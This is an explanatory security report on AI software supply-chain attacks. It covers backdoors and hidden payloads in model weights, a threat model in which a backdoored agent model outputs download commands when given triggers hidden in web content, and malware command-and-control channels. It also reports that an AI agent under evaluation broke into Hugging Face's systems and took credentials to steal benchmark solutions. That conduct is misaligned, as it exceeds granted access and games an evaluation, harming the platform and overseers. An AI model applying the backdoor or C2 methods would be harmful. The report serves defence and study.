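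Removal is more promising because defenders can do it without knowing whether a model contains a hidden program. In many layers, they can swap two neurons without changing how the model works if they make the matching swap in the next layer, which then adds up the same values in a different order. The swap leaves the pieces of any hidden program in the wrong places. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues use this method, as do Gilkarov and Dubin.

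Gilkarov and Dubin's tool moved about 60 percent of the weights in a small Llama model. Wood and Stringer found a way to move all of them. They hid a MaleficNet payload in another small language model, TinyLlama, and tested both methods on it. The older method removed the payload from one type of layer in only 77 percent of trials, because a random shuffle sometimes leaves weights where they were. It never removed a payload from the table that turns words into numbers. The new method, which leaves nothing in place, succeeded every time.

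Wood and Stringer also showed that an attacker can hide data in the order of a model's rows of weights. Three rows can be arranged in six orders, enough to encode two bits. In general, *n* rows have *n*! orders (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1) and can encode log₂(*n*!) bits, rounded down. For 4,096 rows, that is 43,250 bits, or about five kilobytes. The researchers hid a harmless animated picture of about 700 kilobytes across many layers of the language model Mistral 7B and recovered it perfectly from a safetensors file. Shuffling the rows again erased the picture.

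A safetensors file can carry a hidden program, but loading the file won't start it. Wood and Stringer advise defenders to shuffle the weights of models from untrusted sources rather than rely on detection. But a shuffling tool has to know how a model's layers fit together, and they built theirs for language models, not face-swapping models.

### Model backdoors in image software

The trigger for a model backdoor might be a word, an object in a picture or a pattern too faint to see. Without it, the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

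*When LoRA Betrays* (2026) tests a backdoor attack that uses LoRA adapters, small add-on files that people share to give an image generator a new style or subject. The researchers trained only the adapter, not the generator itself, on a small number of trigger words paired with the pictures they should produce. The attack succeeded 99.8 percent of the time when the trigger was present, and the model worked normally without it. The trigger can be an ordinary phrase. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), which tests a defense against this attack, uses "cool car".

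Face-swapping models take images rather than text, so an attacker would need a visual trigger. *BadBlocks* (2025) used a square, a stop sign and a pair of glasses as triggers for an image-generation model, with success rates between 97 and 99 percent.

The research closest to Deep-Live-Cam is on face restoration. *AS-FIBA* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2024) put backdoors into several restoration models, including GFPGAN, which Deep-Live-Cam uses for its face enhancer. A separate neural network blended a faint trigger into photographs. The restoration model learned to turn clean photographs into sharp faces and photographs with the trigger into blurred copies. To make the blurred copies for training, the researchers shrank each photograph to a tenth of its size and enlarged it again. They chose blur because an obviously wrong picture would give the attack away.

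The training also had to stop other faint patterns from setting off the backdoor, so Song and colleagues gave an eighth of the weight in the training objective to correctly restoring photographs with different patterns. They gave another eighth to blurring photographs with the trigger, and the remaining three-quarters to restoring clean photographs.

A model backdoor can also protect people from deepfakes. *PersGuard* (2025) trained an image generator to recognize attempts to adapt it to the faces of five particular people. When someone tried, the model was supposed to draw Superman instead, and its pictures looked little like the five people.

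In each of these experiments, the person who planted the backdoor influenced a picture but did not gain access to the computer that produced it.

### Why a face-swapping model cannot open a connection

Song and colleagues write a restoration model as *F* with weights *θ*, which takes a picture *I* and returns another picture, *F*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*I*). A face-swapping model also needs information about the new face, but it returns a picture too. Someone who tampers with the weights changes *θ*. The program still carries out the calculations in *F*, none of which opens a network connection or starts another program, so the worst direct result is a wrong picture or a failed calculation.

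This argument rests on three premises, which hold much better for a face-swapping program than for an AI agent.

| Premise | Ordinary face-swapping program | AI agent that can run commands |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the model runs no code from the file | Holds for safetensors and normally for ONNX, but can fail for pickle | Depends on the format in the same way |
| The output cannot be a command | Holds; it is a picture or a measurement | Fails; the model writes text, which can be a command |
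| The program does not run the output | Holds; it displays, saves or calculates with the output | Fails; running commands is part of the agent's job |

Even with a numbers-only format, the first premise depends on the software that reads the file. That software may contain a mistake, such as failing to check a table size given in the file. In the worst case, an attacker could use such a mistake to run code, even though the format has no place for code. The software's developers could fix the mistake without changing the format.

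Someone who replaced Deep-Live-Cam's inswapper model, an ONNX file, could change *F* as well as *θ*, but only by choosing from ONNX's fixed set of calculations. The premise is weakest for the GFPGAN file, a pickle, which contains instructions as well as weights. But an attacker would use those instructions to run code, and the weights could be normal.

An attacker could also tamper with the software that runs the model. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes altered software that monitors a model's internal values while the model runs. The monitoring still worked after standard tools such as ONNX Runtime rearranged the model to make it faster, and the rearrangement made the model's structure harder to inspect. But for a defender, this is the same problem as a malicious dependency, because the altered software already runs with the user's permissions and could open a connection whatever model the user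 loaded.

### When a program acts on the output

Some programs let a model's output control something in the physical world. *FlowHijack* (2026) put a backdoor into a model that controls a robot arm. An everyday sight, such as an upside-down cup in a kitchen, triggered the backdoor and made the model output a different movement. The attacker did not need access to the robot's computer, because the robot carries out whatever movement the model calculates.

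Face-swapping programs also act on some model outputs, but in much narrower ways. Deep-Live-Cam uses its face-analysis models to locate faces, and its nudity filter influences whether it will process a picture. A backdoor in the filter might let a forbidden picture through, but it couldn't make the program do anything its developers had not already written into it.

The finished picture may go on to another system. *I2I Backdoor* (2024) examines models that turn one picture into another, including cases where a second model classifies the result or detects objects in it. A backdoor in the first model could cause errors in the second, and the consequences would depend on which decisions the second model's owner bases on its output. The backdoor would still not give the attacker a way into the computer that made the picture.

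### Why an AI agent is different

A language model also only turns numbers into other numbers, but its output numbers stand for text, and an agent's software may run some of that text as commands. If an attacker trained a model to output a download command whenever its input contained a trigger, the agent could fetch and start the attacker's program. The agent would then act as a loader, and the downloaded program could open a command-and-control channel. Antivirus software would find no malicious program in the model file, because the command would not exist until the model generated it.

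The attacker behind timdedid's models tried something similar with a chat template. A user can replace a template, but a trained response would stay in the weights. Shuffling would not remove it, because a shuffled model is supposed to behave exactly as before.

The attacker would also have to get the trigger to the model. *FlowHijack* used objects as triggers because, in its setting, an attacker could not easily slip words into a user's request unnoticed. Many agents read web pages, emails and documents written by strangers, so an attacker could put the trigger in one of those. With several triggers, each linked to a different action, an attacker could send a limited set of commands without connecting directly to the machine.

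How far such an attack gets depends on the agent's permissions. If the agent has to ask before running a command, the user can refuse. If it runs in an isolated environment with no network access and no passwords, a download command will fail and there is little to steal.

The same applies to a program that isn't marketed as an agent but runs code it gets from a language model. A face-swapping program with that feature would no longer satisfy the second and third premises, even if its face-swapping model still produced only pictures.

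## Which checks before installation catch a tampered tool?

Waiting about a week before installing a new version takes no effort. It would have kept users from installing the altered Deep-Live-Cam and the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026, and probably the fake Qwen2 model that opened a reverse shell. But waiting works only if someone else examines the bad version first and reports it. The other checks let users look for problems themselves. They range from reading an account name to running the program on a separate machine, and each could have missed at least one of these three attacks.

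### Who owns the source, and what has changed?

The easiest check is to confirm who owns the download page. A user can start from the developer's own website instead of an advertisement or video description, then compare the account name with the developer's, letter by letter. This would have caught most of the impostors, including the fake Qwen2, which came from an account that did not belong to Alibaba. It would not have helped with Deep-Live-Cam or LiteLLM, because the attackers used those projects' own channels.

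Package names also need checking. OSV's *Malicious code in deepface-weight (PyPI)* (2026) records a package whose name suggests an add-on for deepface, a real face-analysis library. When a program imported the package, it searched for a saved Telegram login for about ten minutes and sent it to an outside address. Anyone with that login can use the victim's Telegram account. Software can check a whole list of packages against OSV's database within seconds, but this finds only packages that somebody has already reported.

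Reading the changes to a dependency list takes a few more minutes. GitHub shows the lines each change added and removed. Anyone who opened the address in Deep-Live-Cam's one new entry would have found a stranger's account that was only three days old. SafeDep notes that the commit was also unsigned, but many legitimate commits are unsigned too.

A dependency list usually names only the packages a program requests directly. SafeDep also reported a remote access trojan on npm called ulid-xyz, which developers received as a dependency three levels below a copied database client. They could have read their own list without seeing its name. Reading the list would have shown LiteLLM's users little too, because the package name stayed the same and many lists accepted the newest version automatically.

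### Fixing exact versions with hashes

A list can instead name one exact version of each package, a practice called pinning. Anyone who had pinned LiteLLM to version 1.82.6 still got a clean copy on March 24. LiteLLM says pinning also protected users of its official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs to run.

Adding a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, makes the pin stricter. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, written as 64 characters. Changing one byte produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If the list contains a hash for each package, pip calculates the hash of whatever it downloads and rejects the file if the two differ. Pip then requires a hash for every package, including the dependencies of dependencies, so an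 unexpected extra package stops the installation.

This protection works only if the attacker can't change the list. The attacker on Deep-Live-Cam could edit the project's list, and so could have changed or deleted any hashes in it. A company that kept its own list would have been safe, but a newcomer who followed the project's instructions would not.

A hash check also fails to catch malware if the recorded hash came from a malicious version. Someone who recorded hashes at 11:00 UTC on March 24 could have included the one for LiteLLM 1.82.8, and pip would then have accepted only that malicious file. Later installations from PyPI would have failed because PyPI removed that version. But many companies keep their own store of downloaded packages, which could have kept supplying the malicious file, and its hash would still have matched.

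Code on GitHub has a similar fingerprint, the commit ID. Version tags are less reliable because their owners can move them to different commits. The attackers who compromised Trivy reached LiteLLM's build process by moving tags. Hugging Face users can also request a model by commit, so their program does not pick up files the owner changes later.

### New files in old releases

Even an exact version number does not always identify one file. A release on PyPI can contain several, such as one for Windows and another for a particular version of Python, and pip chooses the one that suits the machine. Until July 2026, a project could add files to a release years after publishing it. An attacker with a stolen publishing token could therefore have added a malicious file to an old release, and users who had pinned that version might have received it.

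PyPI closed this gap by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). The change was proposed in January 2024 but stalled because some projects added files to old releases to support new versions of Python. The attacks on LiteLLM and telnyx revived the proposal. PyPI found that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. A broader count in the discussion *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* found that 1,295 projects had added any kind of file that late in about a year. A one-day limit would have affected 2,478 projects.

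PyPI knows of no attacker who used the gap. The rule would not have prevented the LiteLLM attack, because those attackers published new releases, and it still lets an attacker add files to a release less than two weeks old. PyPI tells users not to rely on the rule yet, because software has no standard way to check whether a release can still accept new files. People who give pip a list of hashes were already protected, since pip then accepts only files whose hashes are on the list.

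### Waiting for others to find the problem

Many malicious releases disappear quickly. LiteLLM's lasted about two and a half hours, Deep-Live-Cam's altered list less than ten hours, and the first malicious Ultralytics version about 12. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, therefore waits three days by default before proposing a new version, according to SecurityWeek. Security fixes are exempt, since delaying them would leave a known weakness open.

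Waiting three days before installation is not always enough. The false torchtriton package was available for about five days. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, a system that runs models and monitors what they do. It detected the false Qwen2 three days after the upload, and Hugging Face took up to two more days to remove it. Waiting a week would have avoided both the package and the model.

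Users have to wait before downloading a release, since a copy of Deep-Live-Cam saved on September 8 kept the altered list. Waiting also helps only if other people examine or install the release sooner. GitHub argues that maintainers, researchers and automated scanners will examine it in the meantime, without needing ordinary users to install it first. But a user discovered the LiteLLM attack, and only because the malware crashed the computer.

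Official warnings may arrive too late to prevent an installation. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026) came out three days after the LiteLLM attack. It lists the compromised components and advises organisations to check whether they used any of them.

### Comparing a package with its public source

Checking whether GitHub has the release that pip offers takes a minute, and would have shown that LiteLLM 1.82.8 had no GitHub release. A more thorough check compares every file in the package with the matching commit. After the attack, LiteLLM's maintainers did this for earlier releases and published the hashes of 20 PyPI releases that matched their source.

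The user has to get the package without running any of its code. Pip's download command can run a source package's build script to identify its dependencies, so downloading the file from PyPI's website and unpacking it by hand is safer.

Some differences between a package and its public source code are harmless, because the build process adds files. Compiled files are harder to compare. A user can't read the ready-built copy of insightface that hacksider offers, and would have to build the same version and hope the result is identical. The comparison would also have missed the fake Requests package in Deep-Live-Cam, because pip built it directly from the attacker's public repository and the two matched.

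### Attestations and signatures

Provenance attestations automate part of this comparison. When a project's build service produces a release, it signs a statement that lists the file's hash, the repository, the commit and the build script. The user or their software then checks that the signature is valid, that the hash matches the downloaded file, and that the repository is the expected one. An attacker with only a stolen publishing token can upload a file but cannot produce this statement.

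A missing attestation is a warning only if the project normally provides one. LiteLLM published with a permanent token at the time, so its clean releases probably had no attestations either, and nobody would have noticed their absence from versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

Malicious code from a hijacked build can also carry a valid attestation, as the first two malicious Ultralytics versions did. SafeDep describes a similar attack on openapi-react-query-codegen, an npm package with 671,000 downloads a month. An attacker exploited a flaw in its automated build and published ten malicious versions through npm's trusted-publishing system, so any record naming the project's own build as their origin would have been accurate.

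To sign a model, the publisher calculates the hash of every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but whoever made the false Qwen2 could have signed it too. The check would expose the fake only if Alibaba signs its models and the user rejects any other signature. LiteLLM has signed its Docker images since version 1.83.0. It advises users to take the verification key from a fixed commit, because an attacker who could replace the key could make a false signature look valid.

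Users can check an unsigned model more simply, by comparing its hash with that of the original file. Someone who gets Deep-Live-Cam's GFPGAN file from a copy, for example, can check it against the file published by Tencent's ARC Lab. If the hashes match, it doesn't matter who supplied the copy.

### Could a breach of Hugging Face have altered its models?

A user who checks only the account name trusts the model hub to deliver what the owner uploaded. In July 2026, an intruder got into Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset, then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

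Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the intruder was an AI agent OpenAI was evaluating. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reproduces part of Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to cheat on a benchmark called ExploitGym by stealing the solutions.

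According to Dubach (2026), the agent reached five customer datasets that seemed related to the benchmark, along with internal credentials, a database and some source-code repositories. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or demonstrations, and said it had verified that its own published packages were clean. Dubach reasonably cautions that the agent may still have had the access to make an unauthorized software change, even though none was released.

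Nothing suggests that people who downloaded models that week received altered files. But a model replaced by an intruder would still appear under the right name and account. Users could detect the change by checking the file against a hash they had recorded earlier or a signature made with a key that the publisher keeps elsewhere.

### Refusing pickle files

Someone who accepts only safetensors files avoids malicious pickles without having to recognize them. This would have stopped the false Qwen2 model, but it would not have protected users of Deep-Live-Cam or LiteLLM, where the malicious code was in Python packages.

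Refusing all pickle files rules out some good models. Kellas and colleagues found that 21 percent of popular Hugging Face repositories offered models only in pickle format. PyTorch's weights-only mode is a compromise that opens pickles but limits what they can do. In the researchers' test, it blocked all 84 malicious models but also 95 of 252 harmless ones (37.7 percent).

The mode is more usable than that percentage suggests, because all 95 refusals involved models from four libraries: flair, PyAnnote for audio, and two versions of the object-recognition system YOLO. The mode refused every model from those four and loaded every model from the other 12. For many users, it will therefore either work every time or fail immediately, and those who see it fail will be tempted to switch it off.

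### What scanners miss and what they wrongly flag

Most model scanners read a file without running it and look for functions that their developers consider dangerous. Others load the model in a test environment and monitor its behavior. The table combines results from Kellas and colleagues with those of Ali and Case, who tested more tools on the same 336 models. It includes two restricted loaders, for which a false alarm means refusing to load a harmless model.

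| Tool | How it works | Malicious models missed, of 84 | Harmless models flagged or refused, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Restricts loading | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | Restricts loading | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| ModelAudit | Reads the file | 2 (2.4%) | 91 (36.1%) |
| PickleScan | Reads the file | 5 (6.0%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelScan | Reads the file | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
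| Fickling | Reads the file | 82 (97.6%) | 252 (100%) |
| ModelShield | Runs the model | 37 (44.0%) | 0 |
| ModelTracer | Runs the model | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| DynaHug | Runs the model | 0 | 252 (100%) |

Some of these figures are misleading on their own. ModelShield reports a model only if it detects the model doing harm. Of the 37 models it missed, 16 only printed a message and one contained no malicious code. Five others needed packages that the test machine lacked, and ModelShield caught them once the researchers installed those packages. Fickling did badly because it could not read PyTorch's usual packaging. On a different set of 41 malicious models, it found 33. PickleBall and ModelShield also had the advantage of being tested by their own developers.

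A scanner may give no verdict. In *Beyond F1* (2026), ModelScan judged 67 of the 135 labeled groups of test files and made no mistakes on those. The published counts imply that it judged only 22 of the 70 malicious groups. A user who reads "no problem found" as "safe" would have accepted the other 48.

Scanners have also missed real cases, including the two reverse-shell models that ReversingLabs found. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* reports that Hugging Face's pickle scanner improved afterwards. According to Ali and Case, none of the site's scanners flagged the fake Qwen2 in its first three days. Lists of dangerous functions are always somewhat out of date because they have to grow as attackers change their methods.

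Using several scanners helps, but it produces more false alarms. Hugging Face displays the most severe verdict from any of its scanners. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that two of these scanners flagged harmless Keras models only because they contained Lambda layers, which can hold Python code. One scanner labeled such models "Unsafe" and reported malicious code that they did not contain.

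A scanner is also an outside program that can be compromised, as the attack on LiteLLM through Trivy showed. It should run where it can read the files it is checking but not any passwords or keys.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 264 of 705,000 models are malicious, the figure in Zhao and colleagues' conference abstract, and that a scanner catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. No file-reading scanner in the table did that well on both counts.

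- Real alarms: 264 × 0.95 ≈ 251
- False alarms: 704,736 × 0.01 ≈ 7,047
- Share of alarms that are real: 251 ÷ (251 + 7,047) ≈ 3.4 percent

The share of alarms that are real is *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of models that are malicious, *d* is the share of malicious models that the scanner catches, and *f* is the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags. Because harmless models far outnumber malicious ones, even a small *f* makes most alarms false. For half the alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one harmless model in 2,800. If the example used the 91 malicious models from the full paper by Zhao and colleagues instead of 264, about 1.2 percent of the alarms would be real.

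Measured results are consistent with this arithmetic. Ali and Case ran four file-reading scanners on 10,000 models from Hugging Face. Together the scanners flagged 565 models, of which the researchers confirmed eight, or 1.4 percent, as malicious. Checking every flag at Hugging Face's scale would take a lot of work. Protect AI found about 352,000 separate issues in the 51,700 models it flagged, according to The Next Web.

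Scanning is still useful. In the example, about one in 2,700 of all models is malicious, compared with about one in 53,000 of those the scanner does not flag. An alarm is also much more likely to be correct when the user already has a reason for doubt. If one in ten models from unknown accounts with implausibly small files were malicious, 91 percent of the same scanner's alarms about those models would be correct.

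### A first run on an isolated machine

The check that takes the most work is running the program where it can do little harm, such as on a spare computer or a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a window). That machine should contain no real passwords, browser logins, access keys or wallets, so that malware has nothing valuable to steal even if the user doesn't notice it. The user installs the program there, tries its main features, and watches for connections, new files and startup entries that the program doesn't need.

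Virtual machines often share a clipboard with the main computer. Deep-Live-Cam's malware replaced addresses on the clipboard, so it might have been able to alter text copied outside the virtual machine. Users should turn off the shared clipboard and shared folders before the test.

ModelShield automates this kind of test for models. It loads a model on Linux, gives it made-up input of the right type, and records the requests the model makes to the operating system. It compares these requests with 195 patterns of harmful behavior. In a reverse shell, for example, the program opens an outside connection, ties its input and output to that connection, and starts a command line. Ali and Case report a median scan time of 12.3 seconds per model, with 90 percent of scans taking less than 36 seconds.

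ModelShield checked 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between March 25 and May 5, 2026, and found 41 malicious ones. The ModelShield paper describes only two of these as real-world malware. File-reading scanners detected between 12 and 38 of the 41, but this comparison favors ModelShield because the set contains only models it had found.

A trial run shows only what the program does under the conditions of the test. Deep-Live-Cam's loader stopped immediately on Linux, so a careful user who tested the program in a Linux virtual machine would have seen nothing wrong and might then have installed it on Windows. The malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.7 ran only if somebody used its proxy. Malware can also wait for a certain date or input. Face-swapping programs need a webcam and a powerful graphics card, which many virtual machines can't use properly, so part of the program may never run in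 the test.

### The three attacks side by side

| Check | Deep-Live-Cam, September 2026 | LiteLLM, March 2026 | False Qwen2, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the official source | No; the attacker changed the official repository | No; the releases were on PyPI under the right name | Yes; the account was not Alibaba's |
| Read changes to the dependency list | Yes; a new entry pointed to a stranger's repository | No; at most the version number changed | No; the code was in the model file |
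| Exact versions with hashes | Only with a list kept outside the project | Yes, if the list was older than the attack | No; a first-time user had no earlier hash |
| Wait a week before downloading | Yes; the project undid the change within ten hours | Yes; PyPI blocked the releases within hours | Probably; it was online for up to five days |
| Compare package and source | No; the false package matched its own source | Yes; GitHub had no such releases | No source code to compare, but the real model is far larger |
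| Attestation or signature | No; pip took the package from a repository and checked no signature | Probably not; earlier releases seem to have had none | Only if Alibaba signed the real model and the user checked |
| Refuse pickle files | No; the code was in a package | No; the code was in a package | Yes |
| Scan | No published result from before the discovery | No published result from before the discovery | Hugging Face's scanners missed it; ModelShield caught it |
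| Isolated first run | Yes on Windows or macOS, no on Linux | Yes for 1.82.8; for 1.82.7 only if the test used the proxy | Yes, if the test loaded the file without PyTorch's protection |

Someone installing Deep-Live-Cam for the first time on September 8 had the fewest options, because they had no older dependency list to fall back on and the official page was the source of the problem. Reading the dependency list would have revealed the tampering, but only if they knew that an entry pointing to a source repository was unusual. Otherwise, they could only have waited or done a trial run on the right operating system.

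## How does malware call home, and which network signals reveal it?

Malware "calls home" when it contacts a server or page its operator controls, to send stolen data or to get instructions and code. The best sign is a connection the program has no reason to make. A face-swapping program that runs locally doesn't need a network once its models are on the disk, so almost any later connection is worth investigating. The traffic of other AI tools is harder to judge, because many routinely download large files, send usage statistics and contact outside servers.

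### What encryption leaves visible

Most web traffic is encrypted, so someone monitoring a network can seldom read what a program sends. They can still see the addresses of both machines, the time, the amount of data sent in each direction, and the port, a number that directs a connection to a service on the receiving machine. They can usually see the server's name too, because a computer normally looks it up in the domain name system (DNS) before connecting, then repeats it unencrypted while setting up the encrypted connection. Encryption hides the rest of the web address, including which page the program requested.

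Encryption limits tools such as Suricata, which compares network traffic with tens of thousands of rules for known malware. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (2026) explains that Suricata can examine only the setup and statistics of an encrypted connection, unless the organization has equipment that decrypts traffic in transit. Network equipment also cannot see which process opened the connection, but monitoring software on the computer itself can.

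### Fixed addresses and regular polling

The simplest channel is a direct connection to an address written into the malware. The Hacker News describes a 2026 case in which an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code, called Markdown All Pro, imitated a real extension with over 14 million downloads. On installation, the fake extension sent the computer's name and the username to a fixed IP address and downloaded a file from the attacker, who could replace that file at any time. The connection was unencrypted, so anyone monitoring the network could have read everything sent over it. They would also have seen the computer connect without first looking up a domain name.

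Investigators can't always find a fixed address by reading the code. In the malicious jscrambler release, the attackers encrypted the details of their controller inside the program. The Hacker News reports that the security company StepSecurity ran the program and found that it contacted two fixed addresses and the anonymity network Tor.

Some malware contacts its controller on a timer. An npm package called @copilot-mcp/apex, whose name suggests an add-on for Microsoft's Copilot, installed an infostealer on Macs. It then made each infected Mac contact the attacker's server every 60 seconds, so the attacker still had a way in after the first theft. On the network, this appears as a short exchange with the same server once a minute.

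*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) reports a similar pattern in recorded traffic from a network infected with IcedID, a family of Windows malware. The infected computer contacted its controller over encrypted web traffic about every 302 seconds, with less than a second of variation, in at least 69 sessions. At that interval, 69 sessions span nearly six hours.

A controller can also hand a machine over to another server. Microsoft investigated a campaign in which attackers sent programmers fake job-interview projects. A first script registered the computer with one server and contacted that server at fixed intervals. The server could then send code that connected the computer to a second server, which issued tasks, listed folders and collected files. Blocking only the first server after the handover would have left the attacker in control.

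However, malware doesn't need to contact its server regularly. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analyzed ChainDrop, a worm that infected more than 400 npm packages in August 2026. After ChainDrop uploads stolen data, it runs any code included in the server's reply, so a single exchange can both steal data and deliver new malware. The researchers sent correctly formatted dummy data to the live server and received an empty reply. The operator may have switched this function off, reserved it for chosen victims, or planned to send code later.

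### Public pages, messengers and Tor

An attacker can also communicate through a service that the victim's network already allows. Deep-Live-Cam's loader, for example, read its code from a Telegraph page. An observer would have seen an encrypted visit to Telegraph, but not which page the loader read. SafeDep warns that other traffic to the services involved is not malicious in itself, so a log that records only server names is not enough to identify a visit as malicious.

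In May 2026, a worm linked to TeamPCP, the group blamed for the LiteLLM attack, got into packages from Mistral AI and Guardrails AI. According to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026), it uploaded stolen data to servers belonging to Session, a privacy-focused messenger that companies are unlikely to block. As a fallback, it saved the data on GitHub under an author address containing the name "claude". Someone skimming the records on a developer's machine might have mistaken this for the work of Anthropic's coding agent.

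UNC6032, the group behind the fake video generators, used several channels on one machine. Ion and colleagues describe what each of its programs did:

- GRIMPULL checked whether Tor was running and, if not, downloaded it from the Tor Project's own archive. Tor passes traffic through a chain of other computers, so an observer sees a connection to the first of them instead of the controller. GRIMPULL kept its connection open and periodically checked for new code.
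- XWORM announced each new victim in a Telegram chat, with details such as the username, graphics card and antivirus software. It then connected directly to its controller on port 25699.
- FROSTRIFT connected to port 56001 and sent empty messages to keep the connection open until the operator supplied a new module.

Ordinary web traffic uses ports 80 and 443, so the connections to ports 25699 and 56001 would have been easy to notice in a firewall log. GRIMPULL's controller also listened on an unusual port, 7789, but Tor would have hidden it. Using Tor achieved little, because FROSTRIFT directly contacted a server with the same name as GRIMPULL's controller.

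### An address stored on a blockchain

Malware that has only one domain written into it loses contact with its controller when defenders block that domain or have it taken down. Some attackers therefore keep the controller's current address in a public record that they can change and the malware can read.

On October 8, 2026, one such attack targeted Tensorlake, a platform where AI agents run code in isolated environments. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reports that a malicious version of Tensorlake's npm package obtained the controller's address from a smart contract, a small program with stored data on the Ethereum blockchain. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) points out that this let the operators redirect the malware without publishing another version. The law firm also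 notes that Tensorlake's isolation did not protect developers, because they installed the package on their own machines and build servers. Researchers detected the release about 11 minutes after publication.

Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) links the malware to ChainDrop. Unit 42's analysis of ChainDrop shows how the lookup works:

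1. The malware sends a web request to a public gateway for reading Ethereum. It has a list of about 60 and tries them until one answers.
2. The gateway returns the domain stored in the contract.
3. The malware encrypts the stolen data and sends it to that domain.
4. If the domain fails, the malware searches GitHub for a commit containing a certain phrase, which should lead to a signed record with a backup domain.

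Unit 42 found no valid backup record when it looked, but the contract was in active use. On August 4 the operator used a single Ethereum transaction to replace the domain, which redirected every running copy of the worm at once. Reading the contract creates no transaction, so the blockchain holds no list of victims.

An observer on the victim's network would see an encrypted request to an Ethereum gateway, then a connection to an unfamiliar domain. Requests to such gateways are routine for someone who develops cryptocurrency software, but a computer used only to swap faces should make none. Defenders can also read the contract, and Unit 42 recommends checking it for new domains because changes to it trigger no notification.

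Other attackers use the same idea in different ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Six npm Packages Read C2 Addresses From Ethereum Wallet* describes malware from August 2026 that looked for a payment from the attacker's wallet whose recipient field encoded two server addresses. Three of the six packages appeared to be genuine ones the attacker had hijacked. The method was still in use in November, when attackers published malicious versions of bee-js and Swarm Desktop through compromised maintainer accounts. Socket's *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck Ethereum C2* (2026) found that these attackers had reused the Ethereum-based infrastructure of an earlier backdoor called SleepyDuck.

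### OpenAI's servers as a mailbox

In July 2025, Microsoft's incident-response team discovered a backdoor that exchanged messages with its operators through OpenAI. Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025) describes how the attackers misused the Assistants API, which let programmers create customized AI assistants and store messages for them on OpenAI's servers. The backdoor used the stored assistants and messages as a mailbox, without ever using a language model.

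SesameOp first used an access key in its settings to check whether the account already had a storage area named after the infected computer, and created one if it did not. It then downloaded the list of assistants. Each assistant had a description field, which the attackers used as a label:

| Label | What SesameOp did |
|---|---|
| SLEEP | Read a message containing a waiting time, then paused for that long |
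| Payload | Read an encrypted command, deleted the message and the assistant, then ran the command |
| Result | Used this label itself, on a new assistant that told the operators where to find the encrypted output |

The attackers had been inside the victim's network for several months, and Microsoft believes their aim was espionage. They loaded SesameOp through a tampered Visual Studio program, not an AI package. OpenAI disabled the key and the account, and planned to retire the Assistants API in August 2026, but attackers could make the same use of any service that stores text for its customers.

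SesameOp's network traffic looked like that of an OpenAI customer. Blocking OpenAI would have stopped the channel, but also the work of any programmers in the company who used its models. Microsoft instead suggests listing every program that contacts OpenAI's interface, along with how many computers it ran on, how many connections it made and on how many days. Browsers and known coding assistants are expected on this list, but a program that has nothing to do with AI and appears on only one computer needs an explanation.

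### How normal AI traffic resembles an attack

Each of these channels has a harmless counterpart in the everyday traffic of AI tools.

| Normal activity | What it looks like on the network | Similar malicious activity |
|---|---|---|
| Installing packages | Many downloads of code from PyPI, GitHub and other servers | A loader fetching its next program |
| Downloading a model | Hundreds of megabytes from a model hub or GitHub | An update that carries hidden code |
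| Sending usage statistics | Small uploads when a program starts or finishes a task | Theft disguised as statistics |
| Checking for updates | Small requests at regular intervals | A beacon |
| Using an online language model | Frequent encrypted exchanges with an AI company | SesameOp's mailbox |
| Sharing a web link to a local program | A long-lasting connection to an outside server, which passes in strangers' requests | Interactive remote control |

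Shared links can look the most alarming because their traffic resembles a reverse shell. Many AI tools use Gradio, a Python library that gives a program a page in the user's browser. Gradio can also create a temporary public link that lets a visitor use the program from another computer. The user's computer gets past the home router by opening a connection to an outside server, which sends the visitor's requests back through that connection. Unlike someone with a reverse shell, the visitor can use only the functions that the program offers.

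*Not-so-anonymous telemetry* (Obregoso, Tafani-Dereeper and Salem, 2026) describes malware disguised as code for collecting usage statistics. On July 8, 2026, an attacker published it in a version of an npm package for the Injective blockchain. The package had about 175,000 downloads a month. The malware stole the private keys and recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. A developer who noticed the extra traffic and checked the code for its cause would have found a seemingly ordinary explanation.

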